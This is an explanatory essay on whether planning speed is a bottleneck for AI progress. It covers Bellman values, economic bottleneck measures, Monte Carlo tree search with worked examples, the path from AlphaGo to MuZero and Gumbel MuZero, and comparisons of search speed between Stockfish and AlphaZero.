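# Is planning speed a bottleneck for progress in AI?

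## What planning is, and when one input is the bottleneck

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model of the world to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A chess program plans when it runs through moves and replies before making a move, and a delivery robot plans when it compares routes on a map before setting off. Planning takes computation, and the number of possible futures grows so fast that a system can examine all of them only in the smallest problems. This raises the question of whether planning speed is what holds back progress toward general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

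If planning speed is the bottleneck, faster chips and search programs would bring general AI closer even if nothing else changed. Otherwise, they would mostly help systems reach the same decisions sooner, and the money and effort would be better spent elsewhere.

### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a woman wants to get from home to her office as quickly as possible. Her *state* is whatever affects what happens next, such as where she is and what time it is. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as boarding the bus or walking to the railway station. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that scores its immediate result. She loses one point for every minute of travel, so a ten-minute walk has a reward of −10. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state ("take the bus unless it rains"). The *value* of a state is the total reward she can expect from then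 on, given how she will act later. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Hers consists of the timetable and what she knows about traffic.

Now she plans by comparing the bus with the train. The bus takes 40 minutes on a clear road and 60 minutes behind roadworks, and she thinks the two are equally likely, so the bus has a value of −50. The walk to the station takes 10 minutes. From there, the stopping train takes 35 minutes and the express takes 30, including the wait. She would take the express, so the station has a value of −30, and walking there has a value of −10 − 30 = −40. That is higher than −50, so she walks to the station.

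The survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general form of this calculation, the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards (the commuter's is 1). According to Moerland and colleagues, a model adds reversible access to the world. In her head, unlike on the street, the commuter can board the bus, see how that turns out, then go back to the front door and try the train.

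Researchers disagree about whether planning requires a separate model of the world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the usual definition of planning requires an explicit world model that the agent consults. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement, so a network that has learned something like planning within its own weights could also count.

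### Planning at the moment of decision and planning in training

The commuter can plan at two different times. In decision-time planning, she compares routes at eight o'clock, just before she leaves. In background planning, she works through the timetable on Sunday evening, chooses a rule for each kind of weather, and follows that rule on Monday.

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes decision-time planning as a computation that outputs one action for the current state. The planner usually discards its intermediate values and starts afresh in the next state. Background planning improves a stored estimate of value across many states before the agent reaches them, so choosing an action takes only a quick look-up. An early example is Dyna, which Sutton (1990) presented in *Integrated Modeling and Control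 Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna alternates between acting in the world and practising on a model it learns along the way. Many systems use both kinds of planning. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches before each move and also trains on the results of its searches.

The effect of slow planning depends on when the system plans. If it plans at decision time, its decisions will be late or shallow, and a car in traffic can't wait minutes for a decision. Slow planning in the background makes training take longer and cost more, but the finished system may respond just as quickly.

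Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is always better. Alver and Precup compared the two in domains that demand fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse when both were in their classical forms. Its modern forms, which combine some search with learned values, did as well as background planning or better, both when the agent had to learn its model as it went and when it had to transfer to a changed task. One reason they give is that the agent can still improve on its stored policy when it has to act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that adapting quickly at decision time requires an accurate model.

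### Speed and efficiency

Planning speed is the number of imagined steps or positions a system can examine per second. Planning efficiency is how good its decisions are for a given number of imagined steps or amount of computation. People often confuse the two, but low speed and low efficiency have different remedies.

Human planning is a convenient reference point for planning speed. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews brain recordings in which step-by-step simulation took roughly 800 milliseconds per imagined state. Other recordings show a faster replay, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and it is unclear whether the two serve different functions. With $K$ options at each of $N$ decisions, there are $K^N$ possible sequences.

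Suppose the commuter faces five junctions with three options at each. That makes 243 routes and, counting every intermediate point, 363 imagined states. At 800 milliseconds per state, she needs almost five minutes. If she thought twice as fast, she would need about two and a half. But a sixth junction brings the total to 1,092 states, so even at double speed she could not plan one junction further in the original five minutes. If she instead kept the old speed and dropped the least promising option at every junction, only 62 states would remain, and she would finish in about 50 seconds.

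The second saving is a gain in efficiency, and it depends on how well she judges which option to drop. People prune in this way. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, the best path ran through large losses before reaching later gains, which is the kind of path a hasty planner cuts. Another shortcut is to search a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to estimate everything beyond. Both shortcuts replace search with knowledge, so a system can plan more efficiently by learning more, without searching any faster.

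Efficiency has also been the open question for language models. The LessWrong post *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?* judged it plausible that larger LLM-based systems could plan inefficiently, but left open whether they could plan efficiently. The post covers models only up to OpenAI's o1, so it is dated.

### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck, in the sense used here, is the input whose increase would improve the result most while the other inputs stay as they are. Economists have a measure for this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define the elasticity of an output with respect to an input as the percentage change in the output that a one-percent change in that input causes, with the other inputs fixed:

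$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

Whether more planning raises output depends on how planning combines with other inputs, as two toy cases show. Let $P$ stand for planning and $D$ for learning data, with $P = 4$ and $D = 2$. In the first case, output is min(P, D), the smaller of the two numbers, so it equals 2. Doubling planning leaves output at 2, while doubling data raises it to 4. The elasticity of output is 0 for planning and 1 for data. Data is the bottleneck, and more planning alone cannot raise output.

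In the second case, output is the square root of $P \times D$, or about 2.83. Doubling either input raises output to 4, a gain of 41%. Both elasticities are one half, so there is no single bottleneck in percentage terms, and plentiful planning can partly substitute for scarce data.

Between these cases lies a whole family of rules. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula, which with equal weights on the two inputs reads

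$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}D^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The number $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the strict minimum. At 1 it becomes the square root, and above 1 the inputs are substitutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research. The middle row below shows the results for the toy numbers with $\sigma = 1/2$.

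| How planning and data combine | Output now | Planning doubled | Data doubled | Planning without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller of the two (σ near 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| In between (σ = 1/2) | 2.67 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Square root of the product (σ = 1) | 2.83 | 4 | 4 | no ceiling |

The middle row is probably the most useful. There, the first doubling of planning adds 20%, but no amount of planning adds more than 50%. A real gain from faster search therefore doesn't prove that search is the bottleneck.

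Which input looks like the bottleneck also depends on whether gains are measured per percent, per unit or per dollar. In the square-root case, adding one unit of planning raises output by 0.33 and adding one unit of data raises it by 0.64, because data is scarcer. But if a unit of data costs five times as much as a unit of planning, planning adds more output per dollar. Someone who calls an input "the bottleneck" ought to say which measure they mean.

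Some economists define "bottleneck" more strictly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without bound only when the amount of the task, or the gain from one more unit of it, does too. By that test, planning and data are both bottlenecks in every row of the table. The test identifies what a system can never do without, but not what to improve next.

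When the result in question is time, the relevant rule is Amdahl's law, an old result from computer engineering. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives it, if a fraction $p$ of a job can run $N$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

and never by more than $1/(1-p)$. A robot that spends 60 seconds of every 100 planning and 40 seconds moving finishes 1.43 times as fast when its planning speed doubles. With instantaneous planning it finishes 2.5 times as fast, and there the gains stop. The law assumes a fixed job, however. Designers can also spend the extra speed on larger searches in the same time, and then what counts is how much better the decisions become.

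For AI research itself, nobody should be confident about which row of the table applies, because two reasonable models gave opposite results from the same data. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ for research compute and researchers' labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One version of their model gave 2.58, which makes the two inputs easy substitutes. A second version, which counts the near-frontier experiments a firm can run, gave −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the strict-limit case. Neither estimate applies to planning and data, but an estimate for those inputs could also depend on the choice of model.

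### A system's decisions and a field's progress

Planning is the bottleneck for a particular system if, given its current model, training and memory, faster planning would improve its decisions most. It is the bottleneck for the whole field if faster planning would do more than anything else to bring about more general systems.

Planning speed can limit a single system without limiting progress in AI. A chess program has an exact world model in the rules of the game, so search speed may well limit its play, but a stronger chess program need not be any more general. Conversely, a deployed system may do no planning when it acts but owe much of its skill to planning during training. Faster planning would not improve that system directly, but it would help the field build a better successor.

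A rule from Cunningham and colleagues connects the two questions. When one thing affects another through a chain of steps, the elasticities along the chain multiply, and the effects of separate chains add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more planning speed improves a system's decisions by 0.5%, and that 1% better decisions in its own domain increase general ability by 0.2%. Through that chain, 1% more planning speed increases general ability by 0.1%. If searches also supply training material for the next system, the effect of that second chain is added to the first. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and the computing power for experiments, training and running models among the field's possible bottlenecks. They don't list planning separately, but it would presumably come in through better algorithms or the computing power spent on running models.

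There are four competing views about what limits progress in the field as a whole. The first is that systems already know much of what they need, and would be far more capable if they could examine more futures, or better-chosen ones, before acting. The second, whose best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, is that systems lack a good world model. *General agents need world models* gives a proof that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned one. The third is that high-quality learning data is in short supply, although Cunningham and colleagues note the counter-argument that most algorithmic progress lets systems learn more from existing data. The fourth is that the limit is something else, such as memory, generalisation to unfamiliar situations, total computing power or slow feedback from the real world.

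## How tree search with a learned evaluation works

Board games are the easiest place to study whether examining more futures makes a system more capable, because they have exact world models. A program can plan in them by *tree search*, which starts from the current position, the root of the tree, and branches over possible actions and the positions they lead to. The number of actions to consider at each step is the *branching factor*.

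AlphaZero uses a variant called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which adds one position to the tree at a time. Two learned estimates determine where the tree grows. A *policy network* gives each possible move a probability of being worth choosing. A *value network* estimates the game's outcome from a given position, on a scale of −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). In AlphaZero, a single neural network produces both estimates.

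### One simulation, step by step

A *simulation* is one pass of the search from the current position down to a new position and back. It starts with selection. The program picks a move at the root, goes to the resulting position, picks a reply there, and carries on until a move takes it out of the tree. Then comes expansion, when the program adds the new position to the tree with an entry for every move available there. For evaluation, it runs the network on that position and gets a value and a set of move probabilities. Finally, in the backup, it carries the value up the path to the root and updates the record of every move along the way. If a move has had $N$ visits with an average result of $Q$, a new result $G$ changes the record to

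$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + G}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the same cycle for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, and states that each simulation evaluates at most one new position. A search of 800 simulations therefore takes about 800 runs of the network, so the number of simulations is a fair measure of how much planning a program does.

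The selection step decides which futures the program examines. In position $s$, it takes the action $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through $a$ so far.
- $P(s,a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that the policy network gave $a$ before any search.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ from $s$, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$ itself.
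- $c$ is a constant that sets how much the second term counts against the first.

The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually tries every move with a nonzero prior.

Published versions of the rule differ a little. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) writes AlphaZero's rule with $N(s)$ equal to one plus the total visits to all the moves. The example below uses this version. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the one and let $c$ rise with the number of visits. With their constants, $c$ starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

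### A worked example

A player has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let $c$ be 1.5, let $N(s)$ start at 1, and let $Q$ be 0 for any move the search has not tried. All values are from this player's point of view. On the opponent's turn, the search flips their sign so that it looks for replies that are bad for the player.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Result |
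| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 | B | 0.4 |

In the first simulation, the search chooses A on its prior alone, and the learned evaluation gives the resulting position a value of 0.1. That position is now in the tree, so the second simulation goes through A to one of the opponent's replies, and the position after that reply is valued at −0.3. A's average value falls to (0.1 − 0.3)/2 = −0.1.

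At the third simulation, $N(s)$ is 3. A's score is −0.1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √3/3 = 0.42, and B's is 0 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √3/1 = 0.78. One evaluation a single move deeper was enough to switch the search from A to B, although the policy network rated A twice as highly.

If B keeps returning 0.4, it gets simulations three to six, and by then A's bonus has grown enough that the search returns to A for the seventh. If the averages of A and B also stay the same, C gets its first simulation on the fifteenth. A program with a budget of ten simulations would never try C.

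Averaging the results is unusual in chess. Traditional chess programs use *minimax*, which assumes that each side plays its best move and passes only that move's value up the tree. Minimax would have put A at −0.3 straight after the second simulation. But it also carries the evaluation's worst errors up the tree, because a move to a position that the network badly overrates looks like the best one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that such errors tend to cancel out when averaged over a large subtree. However, averaging reacts more slowly to a single strong reply. With enough simulations this difference disappears, because visits concentrate on the best replies and the average moves toward the minimax value.

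When the search ends, AlphaZero's match version plays the move with the most visits. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, shows a search tree from a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed one to d5.

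### How search trains the network

After a search, the visit counts hold information that the policy network lacked when the search began. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, was built to put that information back into the network. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the program turns the counts into probabilities

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

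where a lower "temperature" $\tau$ puts more weight on the most visited move. After six simulations in the example, A has two visits, B has four and C has none. With $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.67 and 0, against priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These become the policy network's training target for that position.

The program plays whole games against itself like this, searching before every move. At the end, the rules give a result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

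$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network when its value $v$ differs from the result. The second penalises it when its move probabilities $p$ differ from the search's, and the third discourages large weights. For the position in the example, the second term starts at 0.97 and falls to 0.64, its minimum, once the network matches the search.

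In the next games, the search starts from better priors and values, so the same number of simulations leads to better decisions, which in turn provide better training targets. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) classes the method as a form of approximate policy iteration, an older idea in which a system alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it.

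The loop works only if the search improves on the network. If the policy network assigns a good move a probability near zero, the search may never try it, and the training target then repeats the mistake. To prevent this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, scaled to the typical number of legal moves in the game.

Another danger is that the value network learns from its own errors. In board games the rules determine the final result, so every finished game checks the network's estimates against the actual outcome. Atari video games can last 108,000 frames, and for these MuZero's value target is the reward from the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of the rest, which is a weaker check.

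### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind reached this design in stages, and at each stage it removed something that people had supplied.

| Program | Source of training data | How it evaluates a new position | World model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Value network and quick playouts | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | One network | Rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | One network | Rules of chess, shogi or Go |
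| MuZero | Its own play | One network | Learned |

The first AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. To evaluate a position, the program combined its value network with playouts, in which a fast, fairly crude policy finished the game and the program recorded the winner. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that learning was needed because nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, as programmers had for chess.

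AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the playouts. It started from random play and trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

Part of the gain came from the network alone. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games, attached each to the same search and gave each player five seconds per move. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A more modern architecture added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A merged network takes less computation, so some of the second gain came from faster search, but Silver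 and colleagues give more weight to the better internal representation that came from training one network on two tasks.

The same team also trained a copy of the network on expert human moves. This copy predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of its own training.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. It had to allow for draws, and it stopped using rotations and reflections of the board to turn each position into eight, which works only in Go. Even so, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. It also beat the chess program Stockfish, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Only the method is general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and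 the chess network could not play Go.

In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules of the game with three learned functions. The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. The search runs as before, except that its tree consists of hidden states instead of board positions. MuZero still gets the legal moves at the root from the real game, but inside the tree the search can include illegal moves and continue past the end of the game. In practice, the network soon learns to avoid moves that never occur.

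Training only requires the model to predict the rewards, values and moves that matter for planning, five imagined steps ahead, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. With this training, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. When scores have no fixed range, as in Atari, MuZero rescales the values in the selection rule so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The commuter's −50 for the bus and −40 for the train would become 0 and 1.

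The original MuZero assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given state and that the search can list every possible action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two later versions that relax these assumptions. Stochastic MuZero handles chance events, and Sampled MuZero plans over a sample of the actions when there are too many to list. EfficientZero is designed to learn from less experience.

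### Learning from two simulations

Training runs a search for every move of every game, so a method that can learn from small searches saves a great deal of computation. AlphaZero's rules of thumb work well with hundreds of simulations but can fail with a few. In an example from Danihelka and colleagues, three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Picking at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average. A program that spends two simulations on the two actions with the highest priors and chooses the better one never tries the third action, so it earns 0, which is worse than not searching.

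Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, brings chance into the choice of which actions to examine. The program adds a random number $g(a)$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's prior. The action with the highest total is then a random draw from the policy network's probabilities, and the top $n$ actions are $n$ such draws without repeats. The search evaluates these actions and picks the one with the highest

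$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where $q(a)$ is the action's value and $\sigma$ is any function that rises with it.

If the values are right, this choice can't be worse on average than following the policy network. Without the $\sigma(q(a))$ term, the winner would be the action that the policy network would have drawn, which is always among those examined. Adding the term can change the winner only to an action with a higher value. The chosen action is therefore at least as good for every draw of the random numbers, and so on average. In the three-action example, two draws without repeats include the third action 49% of the time, so the average result rises from 0.2 to 0.49 if $\sigma$ is steep enough for the values to determine the choice.

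When the program has more simulations available, it divides them among actions using a procedure called Sequential Halving. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies this procedure to the design of chemical plants, with 200 simulations per decision. The program starts with 16 actions and simulates each 3 times. It keeps the best eight and simulates each 6 more times, then keeps the best four and simulates each 12 more times, and finally simulates each of the best two 28 more times. The two finalists get 49 simulations each, and the eight actions dropped first get only 3 each.

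Small searches also need a training target other than visit counts. If two actions have one visit each, the counts don't show which is better, so they can't serve as the target, as *MiniZero* (2023) points out. Gumbel MuZero uses the actions' estimated values instead. It raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse. An action the search has not examined gets the average value expected under the current policy, so the search provides no evidence for or against it.

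Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero failed to learn 9×9 Go when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while a newer version, Gumbel MuZero, learned reliably with two. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier got MuZero to learn Ms. Pac-Man with six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. With a larger budget of 400 simulations per move on the full 19×19 Go board, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero.

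This improves planning efficiency without changing planning speed. The guarantee holds only if the learned evaluation gives reliable value estimates. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to actions such as motor forces, repeats this condition.

### Why speed alone buys little depth

Like the commuter at her junctions, a program that examines every line of play has about $b^d$ positions to get through, where $b$ is the branching factor and $d$ the depth. If it examines $S$ positions per second for $t$ seconds, the depth it reaches is

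$$d = \frac{\ln(S\,t)}{\ln b}$$

Making the search $k$ times as fast adds $\ln k/\ln b$ steps, regardless of its current depth, where $b$ is the number of legal moves per position. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position, so a tenfold increase in speed adds ln 10/ln 35 = 0.65 steps, less than one extra move by one player.

Chess programs get more from their speed by using *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a value of 0.2, and then finds that one reply to a second move would hold it to −0.1. It can skip all the other replies to the second move, because they can't make that move better than the first. If the program always examined the best moves first, the number of positions to examine would fall to about $b^{d/2}$. This is equivalent to cutting the branching factor from 35 to its square root, 5.9, and tenfold speed would then add 1.3 steps. Real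 programs fall short of this ideal by an amount that depends on how well they order the moves. In their 2017 paper on chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues list several rules that Stockfish uses only to decide which moves to examine first.

If a policy network narrows the choice further, to three moves per position, searching ten times faster adds ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1 steps of depth. The table compares the three cases for a program that examines a million positions.

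| Kind of search | Effective branching factor | Depth reached | Steps added by tenfold speed | Speed-up needed for one more step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every move | 35 | 3.9 | 0.65 | 35× |
| Ideal alpha-beta pruning | 5.9 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 5.9× |
| Three moves from a policy network | 3 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 3× |

To reach a depth of 12.6 by speed alone, the program that examines every move would have to run about 26 trillion times as fast.

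These figures overstate the policy network's benefit in two ways. First, they measure how deep the search goes but ignore the network's mistakes. If the best move is among the network's top three in 95% of positions, the search will keep every move of a twelve-move best line only 54% of the time. MCTS reduces this risk because it never rules a move out completely, but that also makes its branching factor larger than 3.

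Running a large network also takes time. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. With a thousand positions instead of a million, a search that considers three moves per position gets 6.3 steps deep. That is deeper than a million-position search that examines every move, but shallower than one with ideal alpha-beta pruning, and Stockfish also prunes in other ways. AlphaZero won anyway, so a good part of its strength presumably came from judging the positions at the end of each line more accurately.

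Learning therefore increases the depth a program gains from faster search. A tenfold speed-up adds more than three times as much depth at a branching factor of 3 as at 35. Faster search doesn't change the branching factor during a game, but during training it lets a program play more games against itself, or search more before each move, and so produce a better network in the same time.

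## What sets the speed of planning

The time a tree search needs for one decision depends on how many simulations it runs, how long each network evaluation takes, and how many evaluations can be in progress at once. If a search runs $n$ simulations, each evaluation takes $c$ seconds, and $w$ evaluations are in progress on average, the decision takes about

$$T = \frac{n\,c}{w}$$

seconds, leaving aside the time spent updating the tree. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), use game-playing networks that take about 2 milliseconds to run once. At that cost, 800 simulations one after another take 1.6 seconds. AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions per second on its match hardware, so it needed only about 13 milliseconds for 800. If its evaluations had also taken 2 milliseconds each, about 120 of them would have had to be in progress at any moment.

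A designer can save time by changing any of these three quantities, but each change has a drawback. Fewer simulations leave the search with less evidence. A smaller network runs faster but evaluates positions less accurately. When more simulations run at once, the search has to choose positions before the results of earlier ones are available.

### Positions per second in chess

In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. In 2018, they reported 60,000 and 60 million for a longer match. Both times, AlphaZero played the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish has since become faster, and the release notes for Stockfish 18 report over 500 million positions per second on the highest-end hardware.

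The figures for humans are much rougher. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that slow, step-by-step simulation takes 800 milliseconds per imagined state. At that speed, 100 positions would take 80 seconds.

| Player | Positions or imagined states per second | Conditions | Source |
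| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, 2016 version | 70 million | 64 processor threads | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
| Stockfish, 2016 version | 60 million | 44 processor cores | Silver and colleagues, 2018 |
| Stockfish 18 | Over 500 million | Highest-end hardware | Stockfish |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 | Four Google AI chips | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | Four Google AI chips, 44 processor cores | Silver and colleagues, 2018 |
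| People, slow simulation | About 1.25 | Brain recordings | Kuperwajs and colleagues |
| People, fast replay | 5 to 25 | Brain recordings | Kuperwajs and colleagues |

The brain recordings come from laboratory tasks, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to chess.

A popular comparison counts positions per decision instead. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the match results, gives hundreds of moves for a grandmaster, tens of thousands for AlphaZero and tens of millions for the best conventional programs. The two program figures fit about one second of search. In the match, each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero could examine 900,000 positions in 15 seconds. The gap between people and programs in a serious game is therefore wider than the comparison suggests.

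### Why the slower program won

AlphaZero could have been even slower and still beaten Stockfish. It won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, in which it searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish began to outscore it only when given 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

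Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may make up for its low speed by concentrating on the most promising lines. That can only be part of the explanation, because Stockfish was very selective too. ChessBase's *The future is here* estimated that Stockfish would search roughly 8 moves less deep if it ran 900 times slower. If that means single moves by one player, each extra move multiplied the work by a factor of only about 2.3, well below the 5.9 of ideal alpha-beta pruning. AlphaZero's other advantage was its learned evaluation, but we can't tell from the match how much its search and its evaluation each contributed, because the programs differed in search, evaluation and hardware.

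Stockfish's own development gives a cleaner test, because its developers changed how it scored positions but kept its alpha-beta search. Until August 2020, it used a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. The developers then added a small neural network called NNUE. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions that Stockfish had searched to moderate depth.

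The network slowed Stockfish down but made it stronger overall, because the gain from judging each position better outweighed the loss of speed. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* (2020), reported that the new version searched over 50 million positions per second, half the speed of the old one, and had a claimed gain of 100 Elo points. On the older processors that the chess site Lichess used for calibration, the program searched 2.25 million positions with the network in the time it had needed for 4 million with the formula. The first release with the network, Stockfish 12, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11, although the developers had also retuned the rest of the program.

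Later versions were also trained on the output of a slow searcher. The network in Stockfish 14 was trained partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. By the time of Stockfish 16, Stockfish was winning the major computer tournaments, and its opponent in most finals was Leela. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, it still consistently takes first place. So the slower searcher's lead didn't last once the faster one had a good learned evaluation too. This is some evidence that speed becomes valuable when evaluation is already good, though the two programs also differ in other ways.

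Stockfish's developers say Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. Much of that gain could come from examining fewer positions, because the figure measures the time needed to find good moves.

### Running simulations side by side

Chips that run neural networks can evaluate many more positions per second when they process them in batches. During training, a program can fill its batches with positions from hundreds of separate games without changing any individual search, but each game still takes as long as before. *Speculative Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Cheng, Kandemir and Hong, 2024) gives the example of a 400-move game of Go with 800 simulations per move, which requires 320,000 network evaluations in sequence. At 2 milliseconds each, these take almost 11 minutes.

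To finish a single decision sooner, the program has to batch positions from the same search. But MCTS uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, and if it started several at once, they would all follow the same path. A common solution is the *virtual loss*, which counts an unfinished simulation as a loss until its real result arrives, so that the next simulation tends to take a different path.

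For the player with moves A, B and C and priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first simulation goes to A, as before. While it is running, A counts as having one visit with a result of −1, so its score falls to −1 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √2/2 = −0.36. B now has the highest score, 0.64, and gets the second simulation. With virtual losses on both A and B, the third goes to C. Running the three simulations as a batch saves two rounds of waiting, but uses one of them on a move that the sequential search didn't try until its fifteenth simulation.

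There are two other ways to divide the work. In root parallelism, each processor builds its own tree and the program pools the visit counts at the end. The processors rarely wait for each other, but they repeat each other's work and each tree stays small. In leaf parallelism, several processors play out the game from the same new position, which gives a better estimate of that position's value but doesn't explore others. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies that found leaf parallelism could weaken play even with four workers. They also note that parallel search in general is weaker than sequential search for the same amount of computation.

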